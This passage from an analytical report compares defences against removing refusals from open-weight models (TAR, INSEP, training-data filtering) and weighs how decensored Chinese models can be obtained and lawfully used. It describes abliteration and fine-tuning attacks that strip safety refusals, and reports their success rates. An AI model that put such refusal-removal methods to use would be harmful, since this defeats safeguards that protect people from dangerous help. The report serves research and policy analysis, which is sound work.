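| Subject | Score without TAR (%) | Score with TAR, after attacks (%) | General knowledge, without → with TAR (%) |
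|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR did much less to protect refusals, which matter more to a censor. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that later studies found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

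### Hiding the refusal direction

Other defences target abliteration. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works because models refuse in a few stock phrases, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal described the topic neutrally, declined to help and explained why. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary replies.

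After abliteration, the original models refused only 14 to 21 percent of 550 harmful questions, while the retrained models refused 91 to 97 percent. Abliteration also did more damage to the retrained models. In the retrained Llama 2, it lowered the general knowledge score from 46.4 to 41.8 and made about 11 percent of the replies incoherent.

It is less clear why this works. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the retrained models still separate harmful from harmless prompts after abliteration. They measured the distance between the average activations of the two groups. In both Qwen models, this distance was larger in the retrained version than in the original. In Llama 2, however, it was larger in the original model (83) than in the retrained one (61), even though the original was the one that stopped refusing.

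The recipe also suits safety better than censorship. A reply that described the Tiananmen protests neutrally before declining to discuss them would already have told the user what the censor wanted to hide. The censor would have to replace the neutral description with the official account, and the reply would then be a state-aligned answer rather than a refusal.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to make the refusal direction hard to find. Their method measures how well prompts to refuse and prompts to answer separate along that direction:

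d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' averages along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ their variances. In the earlier two-number example, refused prompts averaged 4 and answered prompts averaged 1. If each group has a variance of 0.5, d is 9. If training moves the averages to 2.6 and 2.4 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.04, and subtracting one average from the other gives almost no information about refusal. The training also penalises the model for losing its original refusals or its ordinary answers, so the model has to produce the refusals in some other way.

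Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Abliteration raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a defence, but only to 0.05 with INSEP. An automated tool for removing refusals raised it to 0.85 without a defence and 0.17 with INSEP. On an overall score that combines low harm, good answers and general knowledge, INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for undefended models.

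All six of the other defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. One of them, from *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes. Truong reported that it improved refusal after abliteration by 2.16 points on one model and 14.70 on another. In the larger comparison it averaged only 0.38, partly because it left some models evasive or incoherent. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of evaluation in this field, because researchers choose different attacks and measures. A censor who relied on the original papers could easily pick a defence that doesn't work.

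Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against fine-tuning, so a censor who adopted it might stop someone like Lin, who had a weekend and a list of questions, but not a company like Perplexity. They also tested it only on requests for harmful help. DeepSeek-R1 gave official answers far more often than it refused, and a defence that protects refusals wouldn't necessarily protect those answers.

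INSEP could make censorship harder to detect. It trains the model to refuse even when someone else has written a cooperative opening to its reply. If developers applied this training to political subjects, auditors would lose one of their simplest ways to expose what a censored model knows.

### Leaving the facts out

*Deep Ignorance* takes the other approach, filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues aimed to keep a model from ever learning the biology most relevant to weapons, so that no edit could recover it. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strict version of the filter dropped every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a trained classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and kept those it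 judged harmless. This two-stage filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. On dangerous-biology questions that didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training. But when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they found that filtering did not reliably slow relearning.

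*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with suppression needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for the model with filtering alone.

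This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is still very little. Perplexity's 40,000 training examples would exceed it if they averaged more than 52 tokens each, which they probably did, since each contained both reasoning and an answer. The comparison is rough because R1 is hundreds of times larger than the models in the experiment. Suppression might work better in a model as large as R1, since its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

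The 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. One measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve partly because the model picks up vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions about specific facts. A test of political filtering should also use factual questions, since a model could learn to write like a history book without learning what happened in 1989.

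### Why history is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or following a set of principles. A prisoner's name or the date of a massacre is a precise fact, while willingness to criticise a government is closer to a tendency. Filtering might therefore keep a model from learning about particular events without stopping it from criticising the government.

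Political facts also appear in more kinds of text than laboratory methods do. The Tiananmen crackdown comes up in memoirs, travel guides, obituaries, song lyrics and articles about other countries' protests, in many languages. A strict keyword filter would discard much of this text, and a lenient one would miss indirect references.

Removing a censored topic from the training data would also remove other knowledge from the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual words or word fragments worked better than removing whole documents, but still calls filtering a blunt instrument. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medical knowledge also made the models worse at biology. Suppressing the politics of 1989 could similarly weaken a model's knowledge of Deng Xiaoping, economic reform or Hong Kong. Chinese companies have particular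 reason to avoid such losses because the national standard requires their models to answer many questions about China's history and political system.

The missing facts would also be easy to put back. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and they expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data. Their biology documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 producing its data and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. By contrast, someone who wants to teach a model about Tiananmen can start with encyclopaedias, newspaper archives and human rights reports.

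Search can make even fine-tuning unnecessary. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A censored model connected to an uncensored search engine could answer questions about censored history in the same way, unless its developer had also trained it to ignore or refuse such material. But search helps only when someone thinks to use it, and a student who asks for a summary of China in the 1980s may never notice that it leaves out 1989.

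Replacing true accounts with false ones may not work much better than filtering them out. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite biology documents so that they contained errors, then added them to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often increased their scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the text familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess. Official histories could have a similar effect, since even a distorted account of 1989 teaches a model who the people were and where the events took place.

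### What Chinese developers appear to have done

A heavily censored model can still know much of what it refuses to say, as *Refusal Steering* found with Qwen3. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, researchers asked censored Qwen3 models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did almost as well as an uncensored model. They could hardly have done this without knowing many of the facts.

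Other models show similar signs. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5's chat model with its base model, the version before post-training. Researchers trained the base model to produce the chat model's activations on harmless text. The two models' activations then matched on other subjects but still differed widely on sensitive Chinese politics, which suggests that post-training caused the difference. Two versions of Llama 2 showed no such gap.

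Ball and Hackemann, citing the *Financial Times*, report that Chinese companies filter their training data. This is the nearest parallel to *Deep Ignorance*, but they describe the filtering as a way to comply with censorship rules and don't mention stopping outsiders from restoring the facts. The national standard's 5 percent limit for data sources is much looser than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Huawei and Zhejiang University describe training DeepSeek-R1-Safe with ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. None of this shows that a state-aligned developer has tried to make censorship tamper-resistant, though a developer that had tried might not announce it.

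Outsiders could test for filtering by fine-tuning a model on half the facts about a censored event and asking about the other half. If fine-tuning made the model able to answer those questions, it must have known the facts already. If it learned only the facts in the examples, its developer had probably filtered out the rest, or the event was too obscure for the model to have learned about it. Repeating the test on equally obscure but uncensored events would help separate these explanations.

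### The dilemma for safety researchers

A reliable way to keep weapons knowledge out of open-weight models could also keep history out of them. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* would work the same way with a list of dissidents as with a list of pathogens, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their code. INSEP requires only prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer, and the Chinese standard already requires companies to maintain lists of both.

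Keeping such research secret would slow work on protecting models like GLM-5.3, which can build cyberattacks and has weak safeguards.

Some methods would help censors more than others. Filtering weapons information out of training data works partly because good replacement data is scarce, but well-documented history mostly lacks that scarcity. Stronger refusals don't depend on scarcity, so a method that could reliably protect them from both abliteration and fine-tuning would be as useful to a censor as to a safety team. Researchers who want to help safety more than censorship therefore have a reason to prefer filtering.

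But filtering could be worse for people who never try to decensor a model, because they would not see a refusal that could alert them to missing information.

### Keeping the weights private

Neither approach reliably prevents decensoring yet, so a censor's surest option is to withhold the weights. People could still use the model through the company's service, but they couldn't abliterate it, fine-tune it freely or remove the filters around it.

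A company that stops publishing model weights to prevent decensoring can't take back the weights it has already published, and it may lose users who want to run a model on their own machines. Its government would also lose a way to spread the official position abroad.

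## Who can obtain and use a decensored model

Outsiders can edit the censorship out of models as long as companies keep releasing the weights. The benefit depends on who can download, run and lawfully use an edited model. Access is hardest for people who have no other way to read about Tiananmen.

| Group | Can they download it? | Can they run it? | Is it lawful? | What do they gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
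| Companies outside China | Yes | Yes, even the largest | Usually | A strong model they can adapt, without the official answers |
| Individuals outside China | Yes | Small models at home | Usually | Privacy, since they already have uncensored chatbots |
| Chinese speakers abroad | Yes | Small models at home | Usually | Answers in Chinese, the language in which models censor most |
| People in mainland China | With a VPN or a mirror site | Small models at home | Unclear for private use, very risky as a public service | Information that local websites and chatbots withhold |

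### Getting past the block on Hugging Face

R1 1776, MAI-DS-R1 and the edited Qwen models from Lin, Interpretic and Hirundo are all on Hugging Face, which China blocks. L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported in October 2023 that people in China had needed a VPN to reach the site since at least 12 September (*Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*). Hugging Face confirmed the problem to Matsakis (2023) and said it could do little about government regulations (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

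The reason for the block is uncertain. L-Squared thinks the most likely reason is that the site offers models that don't comply with the Interim Measures, which had taken effect a month earlier. Another aim may have been to push developers towards Chinese platforms. One Beijing engineer spent weeks phoning and emailing government offices to try to get the site restored, and wrote that training models had become almost impossible without it. The offices referred him to one another, and his widely read posts about the block disappeared from the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

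According to a reply in a later thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, the main site is still blocked there and users had recently lost access to the hosted demos too, though nobody had measured this formally. The demos let people try a model without the hardware to run it.

Businesses and universities in China can often use VPNs legally, so their researchers can reach the site. Individuals may not have a reliable VPN or may be afraid to use one. L-Squared mentions a programmer who had three years' salary confiscated after using a VPN.

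Mirror sites offer another route. HF-Mirror, which describes itself as a public-interest project, copies Hugging Face's models and datasets for developers in China. MindNLP, a language-model library, lets users download from either a Hugging Face mirror or ModelScope, Alibaba's own model site (*Use mirror to download models and datasets*). A mirror of all of Hugging Face could in principle supply R1 1776, but its operators could leave out any model they thought might get them into trouble. Alibaba has even more reason to be careful on ModelScope, because it has to comply with the censorship rules.

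However, a person in China may not need to import a decensored model. They could download an ordinary Qwen model from a Chinese site and edit it themselves with a published method. Lin did this in a weekend. The code may also be easier to reach than the finished models, because China has blocked GitHub only from time to time. Matsakis says this is because Chinese software engineers depend heavily on it. Published interpretability research may therefore be more useful inside China than outside it, where anyone can download a model that someone else has edited.

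### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. The amount is easy to estimate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model size | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters (R1 1776, MAI-DS-R1) | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |
| 80 billion | 160 | 80 | 40 |
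| 27 billion | 54 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 9 billion | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |

At 16 bits, the weights of R1 1776 would fill 17 data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each, and processing a conversation takes more memory on top of that. A company can buy or rent such a machine, but hardly anyone has one at home. A gaming computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card could hold a 9-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, or a 27-billion-parameter one at 4 bits.

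Users give up less ability by choosing a small model than they did when R1 came out. According to its model card, *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored*, a version with its refusals removed, scores 83.3 percent on the general knowledge test MMLU, almost the same as before the edit. Microsoft measured 86.7 percent for the original R1, which needs about 25 times as much memory. The two tests may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough.

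However, decensoring is more likely to fail for people with modest hardware. They are the most likely to use low-precision copies, and Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Perplexity's smaller model had regained much of its censorship. They are also the most likely to use small models, which lost many of their safety refusals in *Refusal Steering*.

The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that kept its safety refusals in that study needs 160 gigabytes at full precision. Multiverse Computing publicly offers an edited version, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*. According to its model card, the edited model still refuses harmful requests and its benchmark results are effectively unchanged. In the company's paper, however, the most selective edit lowered the original model's engineering score by 9 points. If the released version uses that edit, a company that wants the model for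 technical work should test it first.

Individuals who lack the hardware to run a decensored model can use one through someone else's service, but they give up the privacy of running it themselves and lose access if the service drops the model.

### What the law allows

Outside China, there are few legal obstacles to obtaining or using a decensored model. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the Trump administration's voluntary safety checks for new models don't cover open ones, and that no US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. If developers can legally sell a model with no safety refusals, they can presumably also sell one that discusses censored topics such as Taiwan.

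Access to decensored models could change for reasons unrelated to censorship. In July 2026, the consultancy Trivium China said the US government was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models in the United States. A broad restriction might also cover the edited versions, unless it exempted them.

A foreign company with users in several countries also has to consider each country's laws. Microsoft warned in the model card for MAI-DS-R1 that the model's answers on Chinese politics and history could conflict with local laws, and left it to operators to comply. A company with customers in both Germany and China would probably need a different model for each country.

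It would be very hard to lawfully offer a decensored model to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures apply to such a service, and the national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on its must-refuse list. In Microsoft's test, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent of prompts on blocked topics, and R1 1776 answered about as many. Microsoft's prompts differ from the standard's questions but cover many of the same subjects, so either model would be very unlikely to pass. The operator could add a filter to block the forbidden answers, but the service would then be censored again.

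The law on private use is less clear. The Measures cover services to the public, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports finding no provision in them specifically about publishing weights. Someone who runs an edited model alone on a laptop therefore doesn't seem to break the Measures. Other rules may still apply to the VPN they used to get the model, or to what they do with its answers. A person who posted an accurate account of June 1989 on a Chinese social network would be taking a risk whether or not an AI model had written it.

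### What the download counts show

R1 1776 has attracted far more interest than MAI-DS-R1. It was downloaded 57,030 times from Perplexity's Hugging Face page in the month before mid-November 2025, nine months after its release. MAI-DS-R1 was downloaded 284 times from Microsoft's page in the month before mid-October. MAI-DS-R1 scored higher on nearly everything in Microsoft's own tests, so quality doesn't explain the 200-fold difference. Perplexity released its model first, gave it a memorable name and got more press coverage, which may have mattered more.

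Many of the 57,030 downloads were probably partial or came from automated systems. If every download had fetched the full set of weights, Hugging Face would have sent out more than 70,000 terabytes of this one model in a month. But the count covers only Perplexity's own page. It leaves out anyone who used the model through a service or downloaded a quantized copy made by others, which people with ordinary computers would be more likely to do.

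Both counts are now more than a year old. MAI-DS-R1 still had no provider on OpenRouter in early December 2026. Any company could have downloaded the weights and sold access, so demand must have been low relative to the cost of running such a large model. Newer and smaller models may do better because they are much cheaper to host. Interpretic's version of Qwen3.8-27B went online on 31 October 2026, too recently for a download count to show whether people keep using it.

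Download counts like these don't show where the users live. Even a breakdown by country would miss many people in China, because a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere and a mirror handles the download for them. The figures are therefore consistent with thousands of users in China or almost none.

The gain is perhaps easiest to see for Chinese speakers abroad. They can download and run the models as freely as anyone else outside China, and unedited models tend to censor most heavily in Chinese. Interpretic ran its political test only in Chinese, so its result applies directly to them, while a low censorship rate measured in English might not. They have less reason to choose R1 1776, which did noticeably worse than the original R1 at mathematics in Chinese. A student in Toronto could also send an answer to relatives in China, who wouldn't need the model or the hardware to read it, though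 a Chinese app's filters might block the message.

All the decensored models described so far were made from Chinese models, so they are little evidence of whether people in Russia, Iran or other countries where governments have tried to influence AI models could obtain and use one. Someone who wants to decensor a state-aligned Russian model needs its weights. If a government allows its models to run only as online services, people there can use an uncensored foreign model instead, provided they can reach it and it works well in their language.

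### China's draft export controls

Decensoring future Chinese models depends on companies continuing to publish the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve large models. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Reuters had reported in July that the authorities were talking to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

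The draft would restrict any large model that was trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models, according to 荣 (2026) in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, adds that the rules would also restrict models of any size trained on what the state classes as "important data", and would ban the export of models trained on "core data".

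Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the capability condition. The original R1 has 671 billion, about a third of the size limit. A model with 27 billion parameters, a size individuals can run, would normally fall outside the restrictions unless its training data caused a problem.

Even the restricted models could reach the public. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, which protects the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. 荣 notes that the exemption doesn't cover ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed. For new open releases, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote the ministry as saying that companies could in effect export as soon as they had filed.

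Companies already seem able to release models under this system. Until the final rules take effect, they must register before they export a listed technology. On 22 October, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

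The draft makes it slightly easier to offer a restricted model as a service than to publish its weights, because a company needs no licence to let foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API. Outsiders can't alter a model they reach only in this way, and the company can add filters. SpeechMap got many errors when it sent political questions to the commercial Qwen-Max through its API, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that SpeechMap interpreted these as an extra layer of censorship. If licences for open releases are automatic, the difference in paperwork is too small to change many companies' plans, but it would matter much more if officials began to delay the licences.

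### Whether decensoring makes Beijing less willing

The Chinese government might object to decensored models for two reasons. First, open Chinese models present the official position to users abroad, and decensored versions contradict it. One such version, R1 1776, is named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Second, people in China can get decensored copies through mirrors and VPNs, and these copies could answer questions that Chinese chatbots block.

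The new registration system would give officials a way to act on such objections. According to 玉渊谭天, it is meant to tell the authorities in advance what companies want to export. Officials could later ask for evidence that a model's political training is hard to remove, and withhold the licence if the company had none. This is speculation, since the published criteria concern computing power, size, capability, data and sensitive uses.

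The government's actions so far suggest that decensoring doesn't trouble it much. Perplexity released R1 1776, an altered version of a DeepSeek model, in February 2025, and 20 months later the ministries proposed near-automatic licences for open releases. DeepSeek was one of the first two companies reported to have completed registration. The ministry's stated worries are about malicious code, attacks on critical infrastructure and losing control of AI.

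玉渊谭天 praises open weights because they stop a model from being a complete "black box". It argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more institutions can look for risks and small teams anywhere can build safety tools. The post is about security problems, but the same access lets outsiders find and remove political censorship. An account so close to the state would probably have been more cautious if officials saw the removal of censorship as a serious threat.

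Beijing can also rely on the controls at home that Webster describes, while open releases help Chinese companies win users abroad. The government could change its mind about open releases if small models became good enough, and edits easy enough, for many people in China to run uncensored models on their own laptops. Restricting exports would do little to prevent this, since the original weights are already available inside the country. Officials would also have to restrict what Chinese companies publish at home, which would hurt the developers the open-source policy is supposed to help.
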